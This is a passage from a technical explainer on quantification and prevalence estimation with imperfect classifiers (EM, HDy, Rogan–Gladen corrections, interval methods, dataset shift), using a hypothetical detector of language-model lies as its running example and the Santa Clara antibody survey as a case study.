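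### Expectation–maximisation

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed another correction in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). Their method alternates between estimating the unknown prevalence from the scores and updating the scores to fit that estimate. This is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM).

The update is easiest to calculate using odds. A medium score of 67%, which assumes that half of the answers are lies, means odds of 2 to 1. After the first round, the estimated prevalence is 28.8%, or odds of 0.288 / 0.712, about 0.405 to 1. The new odds for a medium score are 2 × 0.405 = 0.81, a probability of 0.81 / 1.81, or 44.7%. If the validation set were not half lies, the evaluator would also divide by the odds of a lie in that set. Averaging the updated scores gives the next estimate of prevalence.

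| Round | Assumed prevalence | Low score | Medium score | High score | Average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.0% | 11.1% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 28.8% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 4.8% | 44.7% | 82.9% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 19.6% | 3.0% | 32.8% | 74.5% | 15.4% |

The estimate is 10.2% by the tenth round. It settles at 10%, where the average of the updated scores equals the prevalence used to update them. That 10% is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the prevalence that makes the observed scores most probable.

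EM never gives a negative estimate, but it has the same upward bias as a Rogan–Gladen estimate with the negative values set to zero. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2021) shows that the EM estimate is zero whenever the average likelihood ratio over the new answers is 1 or less. A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the score is among lies than among honest answers. In the example these ratios are 1/8, 2 and 12. For a model that never lies, the expected average is exactly 1, so roughly half of all samples would give an estimate of zero and the others a positive one.

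Unlike the adjusted average, EM depends on calibration. Suppose the detector overstates the probability that answers are lies, giving scores of 20%, 80% and 96% instead of 11%, 67% and 92%. It ranks the answers as before, but EM's estimate of the share of lies is now about 24%. Evaluators can prevent this by recalibrating the scores on the validation set first.

### Matching the score distributions

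The new answers are a mixture of lies and honest answers, so their scores should be a mixture of the two validation distributions. In the example, 7.75% of the new answers would have high scores if the prevalence were 5%, and 16% would if it were 20%. Distribution matching tries many prevalences and keeps the one whose predicted score distribution is closest to the observed one. Forman's 2005 paper included a method of this kind, which he called a mixture model.

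HDy, a later version, sorts the scores into bins and measures closeness by the Hellinger distance. It takes the square root of the predicted and observed shares in each bin, then adds up the squared differences between the roots. The distance is the square root of this sum, up to a constant factor. Because HDy compares square roots, a gap of one percentage point counts for more in a nearly empty bin than in a full one. With only two bins, one above a threshold and one below, the method gives the same answer as adjusted classify and count, provided that answer lies between 0% and 100%. More bins let it use more of the information in the scores.

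HDy doesn't need calibrated probabilities in principle, since it compares scores only with other scores from the same detector. But poor calibration can still hurt it by crowding most answers into a few bins. When Igiraneza and colleagues shifted a classifier's scores upward without changing their order, HDy with equal-width bins became less accurate and its intervals contained the true share less often. They avoided the problem in their own method, Precise Quantifier, by using bins that each held the same number of validation items.

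### Would unlimited data give the right answer?

Tasche proposed Fisher consistency as a minimum standard for these methods. A method is Fisher consistent if it returns exactly the true prevalence when applied to the whole population rather than a sample. Under label shift, EM and adjusted classify and count both meet this standard, provided there is some difference between the scores of lies and honest answers. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states this condition for any number of classes.

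The CDE-Iterate method fails the test. It counts flags, updates the scores to match the resulting share, flags the answers that now score above 50%, and repeats. Suppose 4% of a huge collection of answers are lies, and we use the detector from the example. CDE-Iterate first flags the answers with medium and high scores, which are 22.8% of the total. If 22.8% of answers were lies, only those with high scores would stay above 50%, so it next flags 7.2%. If 7.2% were lies, even a high score would mean only a 48% chance of a lie, so it flags nothing and estimates that the model never lies, an error that more data would not fix.

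Fisher consistency says nothing about how large the errors are in an ordinary sample, as Tasche acknowledges. His 2021 paper addresses this for the maximum-likelihood estimate. When the validation distributions are known exactly and the sample is large:

variance = prevalence² × (1 − prevalence)² / (number of answers × variance of the scores)

Here the scores are the correct probabilities for the new answers. The estimate is precise if the detector separates lies from truthful answers well, because most scores are then close to 0 or 1 and their variance is large. If it separates them poorly, most scores are close to the prevalence and the estimate is unreliable. No other unbiased method can give an estimate with a smaller variance.

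Forman had suggested in later work that a poor classifier is often good enough for counting. Tasche's numerical example shows how much precision a poor classifier loses. Tasche measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. With 100 items, 20 of them expected to be positive, the standard error of the estimated share is 10.2 percentage points at an AUC of 0.76, 5.7 at 0.92 and 4.6 at 0.98, compared with 4.0 for perfect labels. A classifier with an AUC of 0.76 therefore needs over six times as many items to match the precision of perfect labels.

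### How the methods compare in tests

The LeQua challenge of 2022 compared the main methods on Amazon reviews (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, 2022, *A Detailed Overview of LeQua@CLEF 2022*). The organisers trained classifiers on 5,000 reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in 5,000 test samples of 250 reviews each. They drew the true share for each sample at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. The relative error divides the error in each estimated share by the true share and averages the results for positive and negative reviews, so it is most sensitive to samples in which one of the two is rare.

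| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Average relative error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Averaging scores | 11.7 | 139% |
| Classify and count | 9.2 | 108% |
| Adjusted classify and count | 3.7 | 17% |
| Adjusted averaging | 3.0 | 15% |
| HDy | 2.8 | 15% |
| EM, with calibrated scores | 2.5 | 11% |

Most of the improvement comes from making any correction to the plain count. Adjusted counting reduces the error by 5.5 points, and EM reduces it by another 1.2. The competing team with the lowest relative error, 10.9%, used a carefully tuned version of EM.

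Better text features helped the two uncorrected methods the most. In a second task, the organisers replaced simple word counts with features from RoBERTa, a neural language model. The error fell from 14.4 points to 4.1 for averaging scores and from 10.3 to 4.1 for classify and count, but rose from 2.0 to 2.2 for EM.

Schumacher and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 24 methods on 40 datasets. No method was best in every case, but median sweep and DyS, a generalisation of HDy, were among the best for two classes. Tuning the classifiers usually made little difference. Igiraneza and colleagues, however, found that higher AUC improved both accuracy and precision. Both findings can hold if tuning raises a classifier's AUC only slightly.

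Recent work has mostly refined the methods that were already leading. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) ranks six methods by their error on 42 datasets, where 1 is the best rank. Classify and count averaged 4.6, adjusted classify and count 4.1, and EM 2.5. KDEy, which matches smooth curves instead of bins, averaged 2.2, and the paper's improved version of it averaged 1.9. Adjusted counting improves on plain counting much less here than in LeQua's two-class task, perhaps because some of these datasets have up to 100 classes, so the correction must estimate far more error rates. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) introduces another method, which beat EM on two standard image datasets.

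### Do the intervals contain the truth?

An evaluator also needs to know how far off an estimate may be. Moreo and colleagues checked how often 95% intervals contained the true share of each class. For classify and count, they built the intervals with the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the data. Their coverage missed the 95% target by 39 percentage points on average. Resampling reveals only chance variation, so the intervals were narrow but surrounded a biased figure.

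Bayesian versions of the corrected methods did much better, with average gaps of 4 points for adjusted classify and count, 11 for EM and 7 for KDEy. Adjusted classify and count had the smallest gap partly because its intervals were wider. After the researchers tuned the interval widths on validation samples, the gaps were 7 points for adjusted classify and count, 6 for EM and 3 for KDEy.

Igiraneza and colleagues compared 90% intervals on simulated data, HIV sequences, and product and film reviews. Their Precise Quantifier gave the narrowest intervals that still reached the intended coverage when the classifier was strong (an AUC of at least 0.86) or the validation set was more than half the size of the test set. EM with bootstrap intervals came second. On two sets of reviews with 250 validation items and 1,000 test items, EM's intervals were at least as narrow as the Precise Quantifier's.

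### Rare lies

These tests provide little evidence about how well the methods work at prevalences as low as 0.5%. Forman's test sets all had at least 5% positives. In LeQua 2022, only about one in 100 test samples would have had fewer than 1% positive reviews, meaning at most two positive reviews in a sample of 250.

The example of the invented three-score detector suggests that the ranking of methods changes. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for 10,000 answers when the score distributions are known exactly.

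| True prevalence | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | EM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

When half of the answers are lies, the loose threshold is nearly as good as EM. When only 0.5% are lies, the strict threshold is nearly as good, while the loose one would need more than twice as many answers to match EM. When lies are rare, almost all the evidence about their share comes from high scores, which honest answers seldom get, so a simple correction with a well-chosen threshold loses little compared with EM.

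Rules designed for balanced data can pick the wrong threshold when lies are rare. Suppose a still stricter threshold catches only 20% of lies but flags just 0.1% of honest answers. Its J is 0.199, so median sweep would discard it. Yet at a prevalence of 0.5%, the resulting estimate has a standard error of 0.22 points, about half that of the strict threshold in the table. To use this threshold, however, the evaluator must know its false positive rate very accurately.

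In published results, too, the ranking of methods sometimes changes with the share of positives or the measure of error. Forman's mixture model did better than adjusted classify and count when positives were common but worse when they were scarce, because it slightly overestimated the share throughout. In LeQua 2022, a team from Leiden entered a simplified form of Continuous Sweep. It had a lower average error than adjusted classify and count (3.2 points against 3.7) but a higher relative error (20% against 17%). QuaNet, a neural network trained to estimate shares, had an average error of 3.4 points and a relative error of 32%.

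Moreo and colleagues separately tested samples in which some classes were nearly absent, and found these harder to estimate from than balanced samples. Bayesian methods did better there than the bootstrapped counts, but the researchers had given them a starting assumption that favoured extreme mixes, which matched how the samples were drawn. An evaluator who expects lies to be rare could make a similar assumption, but with few answers the estimate would partly reflect that expectation.

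## How uncertain is the corrected figure when the error rates are themselves estimates?

Evaluators usually estimate a detector's error rates from a validation set, in which every answer has a trusted label. Suppose the set contains 500 honest answers and the detector flags 5 of them. The estimated false positive rate is 1%, but another 500 honest answers from the same population might have produced 3 flags or 8. Error rates can also differ between populations, but for now we assume that the validation answers are a random sample from the right population, so chance is the only source of error.

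When lies are rare, chance alone in the validation sample can make the corrected figure badly wrong. In the million-answer example, the model lies in 0.5% of its answers, and a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% flags 1.395% of all the answers. The table gives the corrected figure for different numbers of false flags among the 500 honest validation answers.

| False flags out of 500 | Estimated false positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
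|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.50% |
| 7 | 1.4% | −0.01% |
| 9 | 1.8% | −0.52% |

Each extra false flag lowers the estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Nearly one in four validation sets would contain seven or more false flags, which would give the evaluator a negative estimate for a model that does lie.

### Three sources of error

The delta method is a standard way to combine such errors. It works out how far the estimate moves when each input is slightly off, then adds up the squares of the typical movements. For the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a small error e in each input has the following effect:

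- in the flag rate, it moves the estimate by e / J
- in the specificity, it moves the estimate by (1 − prevalence) × e / J
- in the sensitivity, it moves the estimate by −prevalence × e / J

When 0.5% of answers are lies, an error in the specificity therefore moves the estimate 199 times as far as an equal error in the sensitivity. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, has one part for each input:

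variance = (A + B + C) / J²

A = flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / number of answers checked

B = (1 − prevalence)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of honest validation answers

C = prevalence² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of validation lies

When the error rates are known exactly, only Part A remains. The next table shows what each part contributes to the standard error, in percentage points, if the evaluator checks 10,000 answers and the validation set has 500 honest answers and 100 lies.

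| Source of error | 0.5% of answers are lies | 50% of answers are lies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag rate | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Specificity | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Sensitivity | 0.03 | 2.53 |
| All three together | 0.58 | 2.62 |

When half of the answers are lies, the main source of uncertainty is the sensitivity estimate, but when only 0.5% are lies, the specificity estimate accounts for 93% of the variance. In the second case, the specificity estimate alone contributes about ±1.1 percentage points to the 95% interval, which runs from about −0.6% to 1.6%. The evaluator therefore cannot rule out that the model never lies, or that it lies three times as often as it really does.

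Checking a million answers instead of 10,000 lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56 points, because the extra answers reduce part A but not the other two parts.

Estimating the error rates also biases the corrected figure slightly, because the formula divides by J, which is now uncertain. In this example the bias is about 0.002 points, far smaller than the standard error.

### How many honest answers are enough?

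The uncertainty that the specificity estimate contributes to the corrected figure is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of honest validation answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers. The table gives this contribution as the half-width of a 95% interval, in percentage points, at a prevalence of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 80%.

| Honest validation answers | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
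|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | ±1.10 | ±0.35 |
| 3,000 | ±0.45 | ±0.14 |
| 10,000 | ±0.25 | ±0.08 |
| 60,000 | ±0.10 | ±0.03 |

An evaluator with the 99% detector needs about 60,000 honest answers with trusted labels to measure a 0.5% lying rate to within about 0.1 points. Distinguishing 0.5% from zero takes only about 3,700, if the evaluator also checks 10,000 new answers. With a detector that has fewer false alarms, at a specificity of 99.9%, about 6,000 honest answers are enough for ±0.1 points.

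The false positive rate is still uncertain when the threshold is chosen to produce a particular rate. Cooney and colleagues set a probe to flag 1% of ordinary answers, but by chance it would flag somewhat more or less than 1% of other answers from the same source.

### No false alarms at all

The ±0.35 in the table's first row is unreliable, because a detector with a specificity of 99.9% would raise no false flags in about six out of ten samples of 500 honest answers. The estimated specificity would then be 100%, and part B of the variance would be zero, as if the specificity were known exactly, even though the evaluator had seen too few errors to measure it.

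By the rule of three, if a detector flags none of n honest answers, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3 / n. This is because a detector with false positive rate r leaves all n answers unflagged with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × r is about 3.

If the detector flags none of 3,000 honest answers, its false positive rate could therefore still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, it would flag 1,000 out of a million answers from a model that never lied. If it flagged 1,000, the evaluator could not tell whether any of them were lies. Lowering the upper limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 honest answers with no false positives.

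### Ways to calculate the interval

The delta method gives an interval that is symmetric around the estimate. Its main weakness is that it treats the estimated error rates as the true ones in the variance formula, which makes the variance estimate unreliable when the validation set contains few errors or none.

Lang and Reiczigel proposed a fix in *Confidence limits for prevalence of disease adjusted for estimated sensitivity and specificity* (2014). Their method first adds one flagged and one unflagged answer to the honest validation answers, and the same to the validation lies. It also adds about two flagged and two unflagged answers to the answers being measured, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. A detector that flagged none of 100 honest answers would count as flagging 1 of 102, so its estimated false positive rate can never be exactly zero.

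An evaluator who uses the bootstrap has to resample the validation set as well as the new answers, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the error rates. The bootstrap still fails when the validation set contains no false flags, because every resample then gives a false-positive rate of zero.

A Bayesian model starts with a distribution, called a prior, for each of the three unknowns and updates all three together using the flags and the validation counts. Diggle described such a model in *Estimating prevalence using an imperfect test* (2011). In Diggle's code, published by Lancaster University (2011), the prior treats every prevalence from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, use the same prior for the prevalence and extend the model to several validation studies. Because the model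 allows only prevalences between 0% and 100%, its estimate is never negative.

The methods can give very different intervals. Suppose a detector flags 140 out of 10,000 new answers and 80 out of 100 validation lies, and the true prevalence is 0.5%. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for two possible sets of honest validation answers, with negative limits set to zero.

| Method | 5 of 500 flagged | 0 of 100 flagged |
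|---|---:|---:|
| Delta method | 0% to 1.6% | 1.4% to 2.1% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 1.5% | 1.4% to 2.1% |
| Lang and Reiczigel | 0% to 1.5% | 0% to 2.9% |
| Bayesian | 0% to 1.2% | 0.1% to 1.9% |

With 500 honest answers, any of the methods would work. With only 100, a detector with 99% specificity has more than a one-in-three chance of flagging none of them. When that happens, the delta method and the bootstrap give narrow intervals that exclude the true rate of lying, while the other two methods give wide intervals that contain it.

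Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 1,000 combinations of prevalence, error rates and sample sizes. For several methods, they measured coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true prevalence. Three traditional methods treat the estimated error rates as exact. A fourth, from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper, allows for their uncertainty but relies on a normal approximation. Each of these four had coverage below 95% in at least three-quarters of the combinations. The Lang–Reiczigel and Bayesian intervals both had coverage close to 95%, and the Bayesian ones were slightly narrower.

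These results are weaker evidence about rare lies than about common ones. Flor and colleagues drew the prevalence evenly from 0% to 100%, so only about ten of the 1,000 combinations would have had a prevalence below 1%. They did not test the bootstrap.

Some standard software treats the error rates as exact. The epiR function documented in *Estimate true prevalence and the expected number of false positives* takes the sensitivity and specificity as single numbers, with no way to enter how many validation samples they came from. In one of its examples, 6 of 151 young Australian children test positive for a stomach bacterium on a test with a specificity of 92.7%. The estimated true prevalence is −4%, with an interval from −6% to 1%. That interval would be the same whether the specificity came from testing a hundred uninfected people or a hundred thousand. The function gives a warning that the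 estimate is invalid, and its documentation recommends a Bayesian approach in such cases.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

An early Covid-19 survey shows how much can depend on a few false positives. On 3 and 4 April 2020, a Stanford team led by Bendavid tested 3,330 volunteers living in Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies. The team had recruited them through targeted advertisements. Fifty of them, or 1.5%, tested positive.

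In validation data from blood samples of known status, the test had correctly cleared 399 of 401 samples without antibodies and detected 103 of 122 with them. After weighting the results to match the county's population by sex, ethnicity and postal area, the researchers reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected. This implied that there were 50 to 85 times as many infections as the official count and that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% elsewhere.

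The weakness was the estimated false positive rate. Two false positives out of 401 give a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.8%. At a rate of 1.5%, the test would produce about 50 positives among 3,330 people even if none had been infected. Gelman made this point to The Stanford Daily, adding that the county's true infection rate was obviously not zero but that "the data are consistent with zero."

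*Concerns with that Stanford study of coronavirus prevalence* appeared on Gelman's blog on 19 April 2020. According to *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an article in the statistics magazine Chance, it became clear within about a week that the team had miscalculated its confidence intervals, apart from any doubts about the weighting. Gelman and Carpenter attribute the error to misapplying the delta method, which they consider a poor choice anyway for small samples and probabilities close to 0 or 1.

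The team published a revision at the end of April with far more validation data. The test was negative for 3,308 of 3,324 samples without antibodies, across 13 sets, and positive for 130 of 157 samples with antibodies, across three sets. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives 1.2% on these figures. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports the revised intervals as 0.7% to 1.8% before weighting and 1.3% to 4.7% after weighting.

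Pooling the 13 sets assumes that they all had the same specificity, but it appears to have varied. The largest set listed in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) had no false positives in 1,102 samples, while three smaller ones had 4 in 150, 3 in 108 and 2 in 31. At the pooled false-positive rate of about 0.5%, a set of 1,102 would have no false positives only about once in 200 tries. The statistician Fithian showed that the counts were incompatible with a constant specificity, and that once the analysis allowed specificity to vary, the survey could not rule out an infection rate of zero.

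Gelman and Carpenter therefore gave each set its own specificity and sensitivity, and estimated from the data how much these varied between sets. The table compares the main 95% intervals. The reanalyses do not weight the sample to match the county.

| Analysis | Infected |
|---|---:|
| First version, weighted | 2.5% to 4.2% |
| Revision, unweighted | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Revision, weighted | 1.3% to 4.7% |
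| Gelman and Carpenter, original validation data | 0% to 1.8% |
| Same authors, revised data, weak priors | 0% to 16% |
| Same authors, revised data, stronger priors | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The upper limit reached 16%, even though only 1.5% of people tested positive, because three sets of samples with antibodies provide very little information about how much the sensitivity varies. With weak priors, the model allowed for the possibility that the test had caught fewer than one in ten infections in Santa Clara. Gelman and Carpenter considered this unrealistic and chose priors under which the sensitivity varied less, which lowered the limit to 2.1%. The result depends on the choice of prior, but they argue that other methods need a similar assumption. Pooling the sets, for example, assumes that the sensitivity doesn't vary.

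Gelman had reached a similar result in a blog post on 1 May 2020, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study*. His interval was 0.3% to 2.4%, wider than the team's 0.7% to 1.8%, mainly because the error rates could vary between laboratories.

Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were consistent with the claimed number of infections and also with almost none. A Johns Hopkins review of the survey, which a journal published in 2021 as *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, likewise found that even a modest change in the assumed specificity would substantially alter the conclusions.

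An evaluator whose lie detector flags 1.5% of answers, after flagging 2 out of 401 honest ones in validation, has the same problem.

### Correcting LLM judges

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the estimator and the Lang–Reiczigel interval to LLM judges. People who use a language model to grade answers as correct or incorrect often report the raw share it marks as correct. Lee and colleagues instead estimate the judge's error rates on a human-labelled calibration set (their name for a validation set) and use them to correct the share. The same procedure works for a judge that labels answers as lies or as honest.

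Simulations used a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. The interval around the corrected share contained the true share close to 95% of the time at every true share tested. An interval around the raw share almost never contained the true share, except when the true share was near the value at which the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out.

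They also used real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' responses. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers treated the users' votes as the truth. They used 10% of the pairs for calibration and repeated the split 100 times. For six models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which may be tolerable for a win rate near 50% but would be useless for a lying rate below 1%.

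A correction based on a small calibration set can also make the results worse. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, the raw win rates put the six models in exactly the right order in 86% of the splits, and the corrected ones in only 46%. The judge's errors had barely affected the order, so the correction mostly added noise. With 40% of the pairs used for calibration, the corrected win rates got the order right more often than the raw ones, in 75% of the splits against 61%.

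### Dividing the labels

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators have to decide how many to spend on honest answers and how many on lies. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the division that gives the shortest interval. In the terms of a lie detector, it is:

honest answers / lies ≈ (1 / flag rate − 1) × √(false positive rate / share of lies missed)

For the detector in the million-answer example, this rule gives 70.7 × √(0.01 / 0.20), or about 16 honest answers per lie. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 50. The rule's ratio is too low because it uses the flag rate in place of the prevalence. The two are close when the detector is accurate and neither class is rare, but here the flag rate is nearly three times the prevalence.

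The rule is nearly as precise as the exact optimum. With 600 labels and an unlimited number of new answers, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points under the rule, 0.52 under the optimum and 0.72 under an equal split. The optimum would also leave only 12 lies for measuring the sensitivity, too few for the variance formula to be reliable.

The evaluator doesn't know the error rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of, say, ten honest answers and ten lies, and using it to decide how to divide the final set between the two. Ten honest answers are too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%, so the pilot is only a rough guide, but it ensures that the final set has at least ten of each kind.

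Lee and colleagues also asked when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than humans who label the same number of answers directly. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Direct labelling is more precise when lies are rare. If people labelled 600 random answers from the model in the example and counted the lies, the standard error would be 0.29 points, little more than half the standard error from the best division of 600 validation labels.

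## What goes wrong when the error rates change between validation and use?

The Lang–Reiczigel and Bayesian intervals account for sampling error in the validation set, but they still assume the detector has the same error rates on the new answers as on the validation answers. If those rates have changed, the Rogan–Gladen estimator subtracts the wrong number of false alarms and divides by the wrong value of Youden's J.

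Write Se and Sp for the sensitivity and specificity that the evaluator measured in validation, with J = Se + Sp − 1. Write Se′, Sp′ and J′ for the actual values on the new answers. The expected flag rate depends on the actual values:

flag rate = (1 − Sp′) + prevalence × J′

The evaluator, who knows only the validated values, subtracts 1 − Sp and divides by J. The estimate therefore tends to:

estimate = prevalence × J′ / J + (Sp − Sp′) / J

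In the million-answer example, the validated sensitivity is 80%, the validated specificity is 99% and 0.5% of answers are lies. If the actual specificity is half a percentage point lower, at 98.5%, J′ is 0.785 and the estimate is 0.50% + 0.63%, or 1.13%, more than double the true rate. If it is half a point higher, at 99.5%, the estimate is 0.50% − 0.63%, or −0.13%.

The term (Sp − Sp′) / J does not contain the prevalence, so it stays the same size however rare lies become.

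| True prevalence | Estimate if specificity is 98.5% | Estimate if specificity is 99.5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 5.60% | 4.40% |
| 0.5% | 1.13% | −0.13% |
| 0.05% | 0.68% | −0.58% |
| 0% | 0.63% | −0.63% |

An error of 0.6 percentage points is tolerable when 5% of answers are lies, but when only 0.05% are lies, it makes the estimate either nearly 14 times too high or negative.

More data does not help. With a million new answers and an actual specificity of 98.5%, the 95% interval for the rate of lying would run from about 1.10% to 1.16%, when the true rate is 0.5%. A larger validation set would only measure the old specificity more precisely.

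As with chance errors in validation, a wrong sensitivity distorts the estimate much less than a wrong specificity when lies are rare. If the sensitivity fell from 80% to 60% and the specificity stayed at 99%, a true prevalence of 0.5% would be estimated as 0.37%. A change in sensitivity also cannot make an honest model look dishonest, because it only multiplies the true prevalence, which is zero for a model that never lies.

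### Covariate shift and concept shift

Under label shift, the detector's error rates stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) compares label shift with two other ways data can change.

In covariate shift, the mix of answers changes, but each answer would still get the same reference label. In the notation used for label shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. This could happen when a chatbot attracts new users or people start asking it about new topics. A detector that rarely flags honest answers about cooking may often flag honest answers about fraud, so its false positive rate rises if more people ask about fraud.

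In concept shift, what counts as a lie changes, so P(Y | X) changes. Suppose the validation labels treat false statements made in role-play as lies, but the evaluator later wants to exclude them. Of the 5,000 lies in the million answers, 2,000 are role-play, and the detector flagged 1,800 of those. Under the new definition, there are 3,000 lies, the detector's sensitivity is 73%, and its false positive rate is 1.18%.

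The answers haven't changed, so the flag rate is still 1.395%. An evaluator who keeps using the old error rates will again get a corrected figure of 0.5%, which is accurate for the old definition, but the prevalence under the new definition is 0.3%.

### A new mix of easy and hard cases

Error rates can also change even if the detector performs as before on every kind of answer, because its overall sensitivity is an average over different kinds of lies and its false positive rate is an average over different kinds of honest answers. In this invented example, only the mix of kinds changes.

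| Kind of answer | Share flagged | Mix in validation | Mix in new answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blatant lies | 95% | 75% of lies | 25% of lies |
| Subtle lies | 35% | 25% of lies | 75% of lies |
| Ordinary honest answers | 0.5% | 90% of honest answers | 80% of honest answers |
| Honest answers about deception | 5.5% | 10% of honest answers | 20% of honest answers |

The detector's sensitivity is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80% in validation, but 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 35% = 50% on the new answers. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5% in the same way. If 0.5% of the new answers are lies, the estimate is 0.94%, nearly twice the true figure. The estimate is too high even though the detector now misses half of the lies, because the extra false alarms outnumber the extra misses.

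An evaluator who can see the mix of topics can correct the false positive rate. Sorting the new answers by topic would show that about 20% of them concern deception, and reweighting the false positive rates would give 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5.5%, the correct 1.5%. González and colleagues similarly point out that if researchers could observe hidden subclasses, the problem would reduce to label shift. The sensitivity is much harder to correct this way because nobody can sort unlabelled answers into blatant and subtle lies.

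### Spectrum effects in medicine

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many medical tests were introduced with optimism but later proved valueless. They found that a study can overstate sensitivity and specificity if its patients, or its healthy subjects, cover too narrow a range. They also warned that a test looks too accurate unless researchers interpret it and establish the true diagnosis independently. A lie detector would likewise look too accurate if the people assigning the reference labels could see its flags.

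Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's error rates depend on the range of patients. Many diseases have no sharp boundary. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when blood glucose is above a cut-off, and a measurement error is most likely to misclassify people whose true level is close to it. A study that compares very ill people with very healthy ones includes few such borderline cases. In one simulation where 20% of people had the disease, a test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when many people were near the cut-off, but 98% and 99% when the sick and the healthy were further apart.

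They also describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. A hospital study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. A study in the general population, where 10% of people are infected, finds only 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. A doctor who applied the hospital figures to the general population would think a positive result meant a 78% chance of infection, when the real chance was 50%.

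The prevalence estimate would be less wrong in this case. The test would be positive for 14.4% of the general population, and correcting with the hospital's error rates would give 12.1% instead of the true 10%. The lower sensitivity alone would reduce the estimate to 7.3%, and the extra false positives would add 4.8 points. How much these two errors cancel depends on the prevalence. If only 1% of people were infected and the test performed equally well, the estimate would be 6%.

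The error rates of real tests vary too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among people with lower blood pressure, a positive result was 17 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it, compared with only 3.8 times among people with higher blood pressure. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points for each additional point of prevalence.

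An association between prevalence and accuracy undermines the label-shift assumption, but prevalence need not cause the change in accuracy. A specialist clinic may see both more patients with a disease and more patients with conditions that resemble it. Likewise, a language model that lies less often than its predecessor may also tell a different kind of lie.

### How quantification methods cope

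González and colleagues tested how well six quantification methods estimate the share of Amazon reviews that are positive. They trained classifiers on sets of 5,000 reviews and used test samples of 500. To simulate covariate shift, they changed the mix of book and electronics reviews between training and testing.

The table shows the average error in percentage points when half of the training reviews were positive. In the first column of results, only the share of positives changed. In the other two, the classifier learned from book reviews alone and the test samples contained only electronics reviews.

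| Method | Same product mix, 25% positive | Books to electronics, 50% positive | Books to electronics, 25% positive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classify and count | 7.7 | 7.0 | 19.4 |
| Adjusted classify and count | 1.8 | 9.0 | 16.8 |
| Averaging scores | 10.2 | 5.5 | 21.2 |
| Adjusted averaging | 1.7 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| DyS | 1.7 | 15.5 | 20.3 |
| EM | 1.5 | 11.5 | 12.4 |

The corrections work well under label shift. When only the products change, the corrections make the estimates worse, and averaging the uncorrected scores does best. When the products and the share of positives both change, EM has the smallest error, but that error is still eight times as large as under label shift alone.

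In a less extreme case than a complete switch of products, the share of book reviews differed by 50 percentage points between training and testing, and 25% of the test reviews were positive. Classify and count had an error of 9.7 points, compared with 3.5 for adjusted classify and count and 2.3 for EM. A correction can therefore still be worthwhile when its assumption is only roughly true.

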